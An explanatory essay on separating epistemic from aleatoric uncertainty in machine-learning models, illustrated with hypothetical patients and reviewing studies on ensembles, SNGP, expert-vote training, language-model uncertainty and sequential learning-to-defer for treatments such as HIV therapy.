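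### Distance from the training data

An ensemble detects epistemic uncertainty only if its members' predictions differ, and nothing in their training makes them differ for a patient like Carl. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* (Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that large networks trained separately often end up very similar. If fifty copies all extrapolate from common illnesses to Carl's in the same way, their predictions for him will match, and the formula will return almost no epistemic uncertainty.

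Distance-aware methods assign higher epistemic uncertainty to patients who are further from the training data. A simple version estimates how dense each class is across the space of possible measurements. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a design by Hechtlinger and colleagues that returns every class that is dense where the new case falls. An empty set indicates epistemic uncertainty, and a set of several classes indicates aleatoric uncertainty. (Pearson's switching design uses empty sets in the same way.) The method needs a threshold for what counts as dense, and good density estimates typically require a lot of data.

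A Gaussian process gives a graded answer instead. It is a probability distribution over whole functions, under which similar patients have similar outcomes and very different patients have unrelated ones. The arithmetic is easiest when the outcome is a number, such as a blood pressure, and the hospital has n records of identical patients. Let s be the similarity between those patients and the new one, from 0 to 1, and v the variance of the noise in the outcome. If the epistemic variance is 1 before any data arrive, then afterwards it is

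1 − s² · n / (n + v).

With v = 1 and a thousand records of patients exactly like Ruth, her epistemic variance is 0.001. If Carl's similarity to those patients is 0.01, his epistemic variance is 0.9999, and it would still be 0.9999 with a million records. The epistemic variance depends on how many records there are, how similar they are to the new patient and how much noise the designers assume. The formula doesn't use the recorded outcomes.

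Gaussian processes work less well on records with many variables, because similarity between such records is hard to define. A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP, uses a neural network to turn each record into features, then applies an approximate Gaussian process to those features. A constraint on the network's layers helps keep patients with very different records from getting similar features.

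Blattmann and colleagues compared how well SNGP, an ensemble of 500 networks and a Bayesian neural network predicted which of 7,664 men with prostate cancer would die of it within 13 years of diagnosis. In that time, 7% of the men died of it. The models differ in their priors, which are what they assume about the possible functions before they see data. SNGP has an explicit prior, because its designers specify how predictions should behave far from the data. The other two have only an implicit prior, which follows from how their weights are initialized or distributed, and training does not necessarily preserve it.

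On the usual checks, the three models separated deaths from other outcomes about equally well, and each had an average gap of about one percentage point between predicted and observed risk. Blattmann and colleagues then ranked the patients by epistemic uncertainty, which they measured as the variance of the log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). SNGP's predictions were worse for the patients it ranked as more uncertain, as one would hope, but the ensemble and the Bayesian network made better predictions for the patients they ranked as more uncertain.

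To find out why, they made an artificial dataset in which the chance of the outcome, and so the noise, varied in one direction and the density of the data varied in the other. SNGP's epistemic score varied with the density but not with the noise. The other two models' scores varied only weakly with the density and strongly with the noise.

Their explanation starts from the training loss. When a predicted probability is close to 0 or 1, changing its log-odds barely alters the loss, so training does little to stop ensemble members from disagreeing about the log-odds. By their approximation, the variance of the log-odds is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a probability of 50% and about 101 at a probability of 1%. The ensemble could therefore show about 25 times as much epistemic uncertainty for a patient with a 1% risk as for one with a 50% risk, even if the data supported both estimates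 equally well.

The comparison covers one medical task and one artificial dataset, and Blattmann and colleagues do not claim a conclusive ranking of methods. They measured the variance of the log-odds, so the result doesn't directly test the entropy split, although they argue that measures based on probabilities would have a similar problem. Distance-awareness is also an assumption. If a simple rule holds for all patients, a model that has learned the rule can predict well far from its training data, and a distance-based score would overstate its epistemic uncertainty. For a patient with a rare illness, though, it seems safer to assume that epistemic uncertainty grows with distance from the training data than to rely on disagreement among fifty networks.

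### Expert disagreement as a training target

The aleatoric part usually comes from the network's own probabilities, but most training records carry a single label, "diseased" or "healthy", which doesn't show whether people find the case hard to call. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared model uncertainty with human disagreement on two sets of images that several people had labelled, and found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55. It attributes the models' confident agreement to training on single labels.

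In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) use disagreement among experts to estimate aleatoric uncertainty. They first train an ensemble on the ordinary labels and take the variance of its predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. Then they copy each network and continue training the copy on the experts' averaged votes. If three of six experts call a scan diseased, the target is 0.5, and if all six do, it is 1. For a new scan, this second ensemble supplies the aleatoric term of the law of total variance, which is 0.25 for a predicted even split and 0 for a predicted unanimous vote. The method requires several experts' votes on the training cases, but none on new ones.

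They tested the method on four tasks: detecting clumping in images of blood tests, outlining nodules in lung scans, outlining two structures in photographs of the retina, and answering medical research questions. For each task, they removed the most uncertain cases (or, for outlines, the most uncertain pixels) and tracked performance on the rest. The score is the area between the resulting curve and that of a perfect uncertainty estimate, so lower is better. The table gives the score in thousandths.

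| Task | Best method without expert votes | Second ensemble trained on votes | Experts' votes on the test case itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood tests | 4.00 | 2.18 | 2.37 |
| Lung nodules | 2.63 | 2.44 | 1.38 |
| Retina | 9.72 | 6.45 | 6.27 |
| Medical questions | 110.32 | 100.85 | 66.11 |

Training on votes cut the score by 46% for blood tests, 34% for the retina, 9% for medical questions and 7% for lung nodules. Khalin and colleagues report larger gains of about 50% for the blood tests and the retina, but they compare against a version of their own method without votes, which was not the best competitor on either task. The last column uses real votes on each test case, which a hospital would rarely have. For medical questions, the large gap between the last two columns means that the networks learned only part of what the votes contained. The networks had just 450 training examples for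 that task, with two annotators.

On the medical questions, two ensembles of four networks beat a single ensemble of ten trained without votes, so the gain doesn't seem to come simply from using more networks. Both parts of the estimate contributed. On the retina task, their sum scored 6.45, better than the epistemic part alone (9.72) or the aleatoric part alone (19.21). To save computing time, Khalin and colleagues also trained one ensemble on a mixture of labels and votes, which scored 3.18 on the blood tests. When it set aside the most uncertain 20% of images, its error rate fell from 3.43% to 0.41%.

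All these scores measure how well the total uncertainty picks out the system's mistakes. They show that experts' votes contain useful information, but they can't show that the part learned from votes is aleatoric.

### Is the disagreement in the case or in the experts?

Khalin and colleagues treat disagreement as a direct reflection of ambiguity in the case. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) traces disagreement in language data to both annotators' errors and real ambiguity, so a split vote alone doesn't show which is responsible. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) tries to separate the two by treating an annotator's reliability and confidence as signs of measurement noise, and the disagreement that would remain among perfectly reliable and confident annotators as a property of the case.

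The blood-test data suggest that the choice of experts matters a great deal. When Khalin and colleagues took the aleatoric part from one expert's answers at a time, the scores ranged from 2.49 to 6.64 (lower is better), and more accurate experts tended to score better. All six experts together scored 2.37, hardly better than the best one alone. The best group had only three members, as adding the weaker experts mostly added their mistakes. One expert could score 2.49 without any disagreement to measure, probably because each expert chose among five answers, some of which expressed doubt, so even a single answer could show how confident the expert was.

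Suppose six doctors vote on whether Carl will recover. Three have treated his illness, know that 99% of patients survive it, and vote "recovers". The other three have never seen it and guess "dies". The split vote gives an estimated aleatoric variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.0099. The doctors disagree only because some know more about the illness than others.

Votes can also miss chance altogether. If a patient has a 60% chance of recovery and six well-informed doctors each name the likelier outcome, all six will say "recovers". The aleatoric variance then comes out as 0, when it should be 0.24. Khalin and colleagues' tasks avoid this problem because the experts interpret an existing image or text rather than predict the future. A hospital that wanted to use the method for prognosis would have to ask its doctors for probabilities, which would fix the unanimous vote but not the split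 vote over Carl.

Other measurements also don't settle what disagreement between people means. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared its aleatoric and epistemic scores with how much people disagreed about the emotion on a face. The correlations were 0.657 and 0.586, a small but reliable difference. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the aleatoric score's correlation with disagreement was 0.785 when the model had trained on disagreement labels and 0.523 when it had not, while the epistemic score barely changed. This is good evidence that a model can learn to predict disagreement without disturbing its epistemic estimate. It doesn't show that disagreement is the right target, which matters directly for deferral. If the experts differ because only some of them know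 the illness, the case isn't ambiguous, and the system should send it to one of those who do.

### What is possible with language models

Most of these methods require access to a model's weights or the means to train it several times. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) explains that large language models are too expensive to train repeatedly, and that companies which offer them only through an online interface keep the weights hidden. A hospital that uses such a model may have only the model's answers to work with.

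A system can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that group the sampled answers by meaning, so that "he will probably recover" and "recovery is likely" count as one answer, and then measure how widely the groups vary. This measures total uncertainty. To separate the epistemic part from the aleatoric part, researchers also vary the question, but they disagree about what the resulting variation means.

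*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) paraphrases the question. It counts differences between the answers to different paraphrases as epistemic, because a model with the relevant knowledge would give the same answer whatever the wording, and variation among answers to the same wording as aleatoric. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) reverses these labels. It starts from several clarified versions of an ambiguous question, and counts differences between the answers to different versions as aleatoric and the uncertainty that remains within each version as epistemic.

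Each rule suits the problem it was designed for. "Is this dose safe?" may have one answer for an adult and another for a child, and medical knowledge can't settle it until somebody says which patient is meant. The clarification rule uses "aleatoric" for this kind of ambiguity in the question, but for Ruth the word refers to chance in the outcome. If someone asks a clear question about Ruth and the model answers "recovers" half the time, the clarification rule labels the entire one bit of uncertainty epistemic, while the paraphrase rule labels it aleatoric. The paraphrase rule happens to be right about Ruth, but it would give Carl the same label if the model had no information about his illness and also answered "recovers" half the time whatever the wording. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* leaves the question unchanged and tries to infer the source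 from the pattern of sampled answers alone.

The other readily available signal is a model's stated confidence, given as a number or through hedging words. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as one of five families of methods that need only a model's output. Training can make the number much more accurate. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 2p − p² when it gave a correct answer with confidence p, and with −p² when the answer was wrong. If the model is right with probability q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly.

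But the stated number is a single probability, so it can't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Guo and colleagues define an epistemic error as a wrong answer given with confidence above 0.5, and an aleatoric error as a wrong answer given with confidence of 0.5 or less. These labels separate overconfident mistakes from hesitant ones, regardless of what caused the uncertainty.

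## How does this work when one decision leads to the next?

The rules described so far treat each case as a single decision. Treating many illnesses requires a series of decisions, and early ones affect which options remain later. A drug that controls an HIV infection today may let the virus develop resistance to it and sometimes to similar drugs. Before resistance appeared, a system that based its decisions only on immediate results would have no reason to defer the case to an expert.

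Joshi and colleagues designed Sequential Learning-to-Defer (SLTD) for settings where one decision affects the next. At each step of a treatment, SLTD chooses whether to defer, and it explains a deferral by splitting the uncertainty about the long-term outcome into epistemic and aleatoric parts. They published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023, but the figures below come from their December 2022 preprint.

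### Deferring now or one step later

SLTD switches between two policies, which are rules that give the probability of each treatment for a patient in a given state. The target policy is automated and stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues imagine a system trained on data from several hospitals and then brought to a new one, where regulations may prevent developers from adapting it fully. The expert policy describes how clinicians at the new hospital treat their patients. When SLTD defers, a clinician chooses the treatment for one step, and then SLTD decides again whether to defer.

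Each step of treatment earns a reward, and the value of a plan is the expected sum of rewards from now until the end. SLTD compares two plans. One uses the target policy now, and the other uses the expert policy now. After this step, both follow whatever mixture of the two policies SLTD's own later deferrals will produce. The difference in value is therefore the effect of delaying deferral by one step. SLTD defers when

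P(value of target policy now < value of expert policy now − c) > τ.

The deferral cost c is a constant penalty for using the expert. The threshold τ (tau) sets how probable a worthwhile benefit from deferral must be for the system to defer. Joshi and colleagues leave the choice of c to experts in the field, and suggest a smaller value for critical care than for chronic illness.

Suppose Nora takes a pill for HIV. The system would keep her on it, but her doctor would switch her to an injection. A visit counts as 1 if she is well and −5 if the virus is resistant. She is well today, and her chance of resistance at the next visit is 30% with the pill and 10% with the injection. Over the two visits, the pill has a value of 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = 0.2, and the injection has a value of 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 1.4. If c is 0.5, deferring is worth 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, which is more than 0.2, so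 the system should defer today. A rule that counted only today's reward would keep Nora on the pill, because 1 is more than 1 − 0.5.

For longer treatments, SLTD works backward. At the last step there is no future to consider, so the two policies are easy to compare in every state. The step before uses the values just calculated, and so on back to the start. The value of state s at time t under a policy π is

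V_t(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) · [r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · V_t+1(s′)]

where a is a treatment, r is its immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. Because the values already include later deferrals, SLTD can defer before anything has gone wrong.

### Sampling possible environments

Nora's 30% and 10% would be estimates, possibly based on very few records. SLTD therefore draws many possible environments, each with its own set of transition probabilities, from a distribution that reflects how much data the hospital has. If 3 of 10 past patients developed resistance, and every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, 95% of the draws for that rate would lie between about 11% and 61%. With 300 of 1,000 patients, they would lie between about 27% and 33%.

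SLTD calculates the values of both plans in each of K sampled environments. It estimates the probability in the rule as the share of environments in which deferring now is better by more than c. Joshi and colleagues used K = 200. If 60 of the 200 environments met this condition, the estimate would be 0.3, so SLTD would defer if τ were 0.2 but not if it were 0.4.

Those two thresholds gave the best results in their experiments. With τ at 0.2, SLTD can defer even when there is no reason to in nearly 80% of the sampled environments. A doctor should therefore interpret a deferral to mean that there is a substantial chance the expert would do better, but not necessarily that she probably would.

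SLTD also estimates the environment separately for each time step, so it allows a treatment's effects to change in any way over time. But this leaves less data for each estimate, because each one uses only the records from its own step.

### What the experiments found

Joshi and colleagues tested SLTD in four settings:

- The synthetic environment has eight states, two actions and 15 steps. One state has a reward of −5 and the others have a reward of 1. The target policy takes actions that make the bad state more likely, and the better action switches partway through.
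- The diabetes test uses an open-source version of a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The system chooses among 25 combinations of doses for simulated adolescents over 24 hours, while each patient's physiology gradually changes into another's.
- HIV case I uses records of 32,960 patients from the EuResist database, who had an average of 14 years of data. The target policy is a first-line therapy, and the expert policy is a second-line therapy for possible drug resistance.
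- HIV case II uses the same database. The target policy is a therapy for one viral subtype, and the expert policy is a therapy that clinicians supplied for another subtype, which mutates faster.

The table gives the average value, then the share of steps deferred. Higher values are better, and all of them exclude the deferral cost.

| Method | Synthetic | Diabetes | HIV case I | HIV case II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
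| Target policy alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Expert policy alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| SLTD | 8.03 (51%) | 36.93 (40%) | 14.79 (34%) | 8.75 (46%) |
| SLTD, one sampled environment | 8.01 (51%) | 36.68 (30%) | 9.31 (52%) | 6.49 (37%) |
| SLTD, assuming no change over time | 5.59 (100%) | 34.33 (100%) | 11.02 (63%) | 4.29 (32%) |
| SLTD, judging by immediate reward | 5.58 (100%) | 36.82 (41%) | 9.67 (53%) | 4.59 (34%) |
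| Mozannar and Sontag's method | 6.37 (47%) | −15.16 (1%) | 3.82 (29%) | 4.73 (42%) |
| Madras and colleagues' method | 5.73 (100%) | 35.39 (33%) | 3.33 (40%) | 4.97 (36%) |

SLTD had the highest value in every column. It can do better than the expert policy because the target policy is better in some states. In HIV case I, its lead over the expert policy is within the margins of error, but it deferred only about a third of the time.

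Considering later outcomes mattered most where treatments act slowly. In HIV case I, considering only immediate reward cut the value from 14.79 to 9.67. In the diabetes test, doing so made almost no difference, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to how soon a dose takes effect.

The HIV results need more caution than the others. No patient received a treatment that SLTD chose. Instead, Joshi and colleagues fitted a model of the disease to the records, simulated patients from it and scored every method on them. They acknowledge that errors in the fitted model could bias the comparison. SLTD tended to defer more when treatment had failed to suppress the virus or when resistance had appeared, which is reassuring because patients typically need a different therapy at those points.

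### Splitting the uncertainty at a deferral

When SLTD defers, it can also give the doctor the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the uncertainty about the long-term outcome. To calculate these, Joshi and colleagues simulated one patient until the first deferral and then simulated 10,000 continuations. They applied the law of total variance to the outcome R, with the sampled environment M in place of the unknown probability. The aleatoric part is the average variance of R within an environment. The epistemic part, which they call modelling uncertainty, is the variance of the average R across environments.

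| Test | Step of first deferral | Mean outcome | Total variance | Modelling uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | 3.42 | 26.190 | 0.233 | 0.9% |
| Diabetes | 3 | 73.669 | 3418.17 | 34.160 | 1.0% |

In the synthetic test, removing all the modelling uncertainty would cut the standard deviation only from 5.12 to 5.09, so better knowledge of the environment would hardly help to predict the outcome.

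Joshi and colleagues define R as the reward at the final step, but these numbers don't fit that definition. In the synthetic environment, a single reward is either 1 or −5, so its mean can't exceed 1 and its variance can't exceed 9. The reported figures must describe a sum of rewards over several steps. A doctor would need to know which outcome the uncertainty refers to before she could use it.

The table also covers only one simulated patient per test, and Joshi and colleagues calculated the split only for the two tests with discrete states, which leaves out HIV. Their comparison with a single sampled environment suggests that modelling uncertainty matters most for HIV. Sampling one environment instead of 200 means assuming that this one draw describes the patient's future perfectly. In the synthetic and diabetes tests, this barely changed the value, which agrees with the 1% shares. In HIV,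 it lowered the value by 37% in case I and 26% in case II.

That drop is indirect evidence, though, because it measures how much a random draw harms SLTD's decisions, not the epistemic share of the variance. The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop. Joshi and colleagues scored the HIV policies in the single environment that best fitted the records, and 200 draws will usually centre near that environment, while one draw may be far from it.

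### Uncertainty about later steps

A less visible problem with the split is that it counts uncertainty about later steps as aleatoric, even when that uncertainty comes from a lack of data. This happens because, as the paper's appendix shows, M stands for the environment at the step where SLTD defers, and the calculation averages over what the environment might be at later steps.

Suppose the hospital knows exactly how Nora will respond to treatment at this visit. At the next visit she will start a new drug, which works for either 99% of patients or 1%, with equal probability. Let R be 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't, so its total variance is 0.25. Because nothing is unknown about this visit, the split is 0.25 aleatoric and 0 epistemic. If M covered both visits, the split would be 0.0099 aleatoric and 0.2401 epistemic, the same as Carl's. Given the first split, the doctor would attribute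 Nora's outcome to chance, although a few records of the new drug could show which rate is right.

Joshi and colleagues also draw the environments from a distribution with parameters fixed at a single estimate, which leaves out uncertainty about those parameters. Both choices make the epistemic share smaller, so the reported 1% is better read as a lower limit on what the hospital doesn't know.

### Is a changing environment irreducible?

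Joshi and colleagues attribute the other 99% mainly to change in the environment over time, and conclude that collecting data generally can't reduce it. The split doesn't support this explanation, because its aleatoric term measures how much outcomes vary within a sampled environment, whether or not that environment changes. If a coin's bias moves from 50% to 90% on a published schedule, the tosses are still random, but the change in bias adds no uncertainty for anyone who has the schedule. Measuring how much of the variance comes from change would require comparing the same environment with and without change.

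In the diabetes test, each simulated adolescent turns into another on a schedule fixed in advance. SLTD models every time step separately, so it can learn the average effect of this change. But the simulator picks the two adolescents at random for each run, and SLTD receives only the blood glucose level, sorted into 13 ranges, so it does not observe differences in how strongly patients respond to insulin. If the hospital measured that response, part of the "irreducible" variance would probably become predictable, as Ruth's did with the blood marker.

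An unexpected change also produces epistemic uncertainty. In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study an automated agent that is told its environment has changed but not how. One example is dispatching ambulances in a city after traffic patterns have shifted. They classify the agent's ignorance of the new conditions as epistemic, because observations can reduce it, and the remaining randomness as aleatoric. Under their method, the agent plans for the worst outcome in unfamiliar situations and becomes less cautious where it has gathered enough data, unless aleatoric uncertainty there is high.

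Luo and colleagues assume that something else has already detected the change, but a doctor may have only a run of bad results to go on. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty as a particular challenge here, and raises the question of how many unlikely events an agent must observe before it concludes that the environment has changed.

As a simple case, suppose a drug normally fails in 5% of patients but would fail in 50% if a resistant strain had arrived, and the initial probability of such a strain is 1%. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises to 9% after one failure, 50% after two in a row, and 91% after three. The first failure is most likely bad luck, but by the third the hospital's model of the drug is probably out of date. These probabilities depend heavily on the initial estimate, which is often little more than a guess.

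If a system wrongly assumes its environment doesn't change, its uncertainty estimates may not reveal the mistake. The version of SLTD built on that assumption deferred at every step in the synthetic and diabetes tests and did about as well as the expert policy alone. Yet Joshi and colleagues found no major difference between its long-term uncertainty and the full version's. All the environments the simpler version samples share the same mistaken assumption.

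### The expert in the calculation

In these experiments, policies stood in for human experts. For diabetes, Joshi and colleagues trained an algorithm to act as the clinician and made it choose some actions at random, so SLTD may have outperformed it partly by avoiding those random choices. Clinicians supplied therapies for the HIV cases, but none of them took over a deferred patient or saw the variance split into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

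A policy depends only on the patient's recorded state. If a doctor chooses an injection because of something she noticed during the examination but didn't record, the expert policy can represent her choice only as random variation. The calculation therefore leaves out the private knowledge that made deferral worthwhile for Ruth.

SLTD also assumes that the doctor will follow the expert policy whenever it defers. But the explanation is meant to help her decide whether to do something else, such as gather more data or treat the patient with special care. If she does, she departs from the policy SLTD used to calculate the benefit of deferring and the variance it reported. Joshi and colleagues say that SLTD can handle some deviations, and leave large ones to future work.

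### Later methods for sequences of decisions

More recent methods relax the assumption that an expert's accuracy and the cost of deferral are constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that people's accuracy varies over time with fatigue and cognitive biases. Their system uses the expert's recent results to predict how reliable she will be on the next case. They tested it on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have a queue of cases waiting. In its method, the cost of deferral depends on the state of the queue, whereas SLTD's c stays the same however busy the doctor is. The system also can't learn from a deferred case until the expert has reached it.

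Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, study repeated forecasts, where a system can issue its own forecast or pay for an expert's. Consulting an expert gives the system new information but doesn't change the outcome, whereas deferring Nora's case changes her treatment. If Y is the outcome, H the expert's forecast and f the system's own, the expected squared errors are

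expert: (E[H] − E[Y])² + Var(H) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(H, Y)

system: (f − E[Y])² + Var(Y)

The variance of the outcome appears in both lines, so it cancels when the system compares them. A high covariance favours the expert, because it means her forecasts rise and fall with the outcome. Suppose the outcome and the expert's forecasts both have a variance of 4, all the averages are equal and the fee is 0.5. With a covariance of 3, the expert's error plus the fee is 2.5, compared with 4 for the system, so the system should defer to her. With a covariance of 1, the expert's total is 6.5, so the system should use its own forecast, even though the outcome is as uncertain as before. On three real datasets, Montreuil and colleagues' method had a lower average cost than eight alternatives.

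Other researchers apply sequential deferral to agents built on language models, which carry out a task through a series of actions. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty to decide when an agent should defer a step, though it defers to a larger model, not a person. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes choosing when to defer as an optimal-stopping problem. An agent that waits may learn whether it needs help, but it may also take an action that nobody can undo. Instead of deferring, an agent can keep control and ask the user a question, but whether this helps depends on the kind of uncertainty. Asking can clarify ambiguous instructions, which looking up more facts won't do, but it doesn't help when the agent lacks a fact that the user doesn't know either.

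SLTD learns from records of how experts acted in the new environment, and a developer may not have these. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested agents that never met the expert during training. At each step of an unfamiliar task, the agent either acted or gave control to a simulated expert, and it could take control back later. To choose a deferral policy in advance, the researchers simulated this situation on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent in the agent's role and the fully trained agent as the expert. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and robot tasks, and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. No method was consistently the best, and all of them performed substantially worse than a near-optimal policy that had access to the expert and the test tasks.

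## How far can the measured split be trusted?

A hospital that displays separate epistemic and aleatoric figures has to choose a definition of each, and the definitions in use conflict. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) collects the main ones. The choice can reverse whether the uncertainty about a patient is labelled epistemic or aleatoric, even when the system has unlimited data.

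### One patient, opposite labels

Omar's hospital has a hundred thousand records of patients' levels of one hormone. Half of the patients have a middling level, and 99% of them recover. The other half are divided equally between very low and very high levels, and only 1% of them recover. The system can fit only a straight line, so as the hormone level rises, the predicted chance of recovery can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same. The low and high groups cancel out, and the best line is flat at 50%. The system therefore gives Omar, whose level is middling, a 50% chance of recovery, although his true chance is 99%.

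The system's expected squared error for Omar is 0.25. Of this, 0.0099 is the true variance of his outcome, and 0.2401 is the square of the 0.49 gap between the stated and true probabilities. The table shows how each definition applies to him.

| Definition | Result for Omar |
|---|---|
| Aleatoric uncertainty is the error of the best model in the allowed class | All 0.25 is aleatoric |
| Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the outcome among patients with the same measurements | Only 0.0099 is aleatoric |
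| Epistemic uncertainty is distance from the training data | Low, because many patients have his hormone level |
| Epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among the plausible models | Close to 0, because only a flat line fits |
| Epistemic uncertainty is whatever remains after subtracting the aleatoric part | 0 or 0.2401, depending on the aleatoric definition |
| The labels state which uncertainty the designers intend to reduce | Epistemic if they plan to replace the straight line, otherwise aleatoric |

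The best-model definition and the variance definition give opposite labels to the same error of 0.2401, and both are defensible. More records would not reduce the error while the system is limited to straight lines, but a curve fitted to the records the hospital already has would remove nearly all of it. The error is therefore irreducible in one sense and easy to reduce in another, and a doctor who sees "aleatoric" on Omar's file can't tell which sense the designers meant.

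### Estimates that rise and fall together

Even with an agreed definition, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates may not measure different things. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also under-represented in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of 0.45 at most. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the correlation reached 0.91 for one model.

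If the true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties are correlated, accurate estimates of them must be correlated too, as de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. In a hospital, for example, patients with rare illnesses may also have less predictable outcomes. A correlation closer to zero is therefore not always better, although *HybridFlow* (2025) treats it as a sign of better separation and reports the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation on several datasets.

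They also show why each estimate must do more than track its own kind of uncertainty. Total uncertainty rises when either kind rises, so a system could meet that requirement by displaying the total under both headings. To separate the two kinds, the epistemic estimate must also stay constant when only the noise changes, and the aleatoric estimate must stay constant when only the amount of data changes.

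Checking the estimates directly requires knowing the true uncertainties. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the measurements from 13 real datasets and generated artificial outcomes for them. They drew each outcome from a known family of functions with known noise, so they could calculate how much uncertainty of each kind would remain for an analyst who knew the family and the noise and had seen the training data. They then ranked the test cases by each of 17 methods' estimates and compared these rankings with the true ones. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. A variant of SNGP was one of the two best methods for both kinds, which is consistent with Blattmann and colleagues' result on prostate cancer.

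In these data, the true epistemic and aleatoric variances had a correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true variances, but the worst method's estimates had a correlation of 1.00. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues reported, at least if "epistemic" means the variance among plausible functions. If it also includes the system's bias, most methods' estimates are again more entangled than they should be. The newer study covers only numerical outcomes, whereas the ImageNet study covers classification, so the newer result may not carry over to a yes/no diagnosis.

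### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

The entropy split usually uses mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict between the candidate probabilities more than lack of knowledge.

Suppose Grace has an illness nobody has seen before, and the system treats every recovery rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Her mutual information is only 0.28 bits. Carl's is 0.92 bits, although the system has narrowed his recovery rate down to two values. If the hospital labelled each patient's uncertainty by its larger component, it would label Carl's "epistemic" and Grace's "aleatoric", even though the system has less information about Grace's recovery rate.

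Mutual information is still a good guide to which record would be most informative, since one recovery would almost settle Carl's rate but leave a wide range of rates possible for Grace's illness. But it is a poor guide to how little the system knows. The ICLR blog post describes this as a dispute between researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models and those who define it by how many models remain plausible. When the only plausible probabilities are 0 and 1, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under the first definition and close to zero under the second.

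Wimmer and colleagues also object that the mutual information depends on where the candidates lie, as well as how far apart they are. If half of an ensemble outputs 0.4 and half outputs 0.6, the mutual information is 0.03 bits. If the halves output 0.01 and 0.21, it is 0.09 bits, three times as much for the same gap.

Adding the components creates another problem, because the total can't exceed 1 bit for a yes/no outcome. When every member of an ensemble outputs 0.5, the aleatoric part is already 1 bit, so the epistemic part has to be zero, no matter how much relevant information the system lacks. Zero would be right for Ruth but badly wrong for Omar.

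### When every member makes the same mistake

Suppose Omar's hospital trains an ensemble of ten straight-line models. All ten are nearly flat at 50%, so the law of total variance gives an aleatoric part of 0.25 and an epistemic part of about 0. Ruth's figures are the same. The models agree because they all assume a straight line, but the formula counts any agreement as low epistemic uncertainty.

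More flexible models can fail in the same way. *Position* trains an ensemble of neural networks on an artificial curve that wiggles rapidly with almost no noise on the left and runs smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. The networks smooth over the wiggles because regularisation, which stops a network from memorising its data, also pulls it toward simple shapes. Each network learns its noise estimate from its own errors, so it treats this systematic error as noise. The ensemble therefore reports high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty on the left, the reverse of the truth.

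*Position*'s second criticism concerns the part of epistemic uncertainty that does come from variation between models. The members of a standard ensemble all train on the same records, so their disagreement can't show how much the predictions would have changed if the hospital had collected different records. *Position* trained models on 20 separate datasets, with 10 starting points each, and found that the ensemble's epistemic estimate was smaller than the variation among those models. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) agrees that ensembles capture only the part due to randomness in training, but finds that this appears to be the larger part.

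That defence doesn't help with shared bias, which neither part of the split includes. All 17 methods in Wizgall and colleagues' comparison tracked the variance among plausible functions more closely than they tracked the expected excess error, which includes bias.

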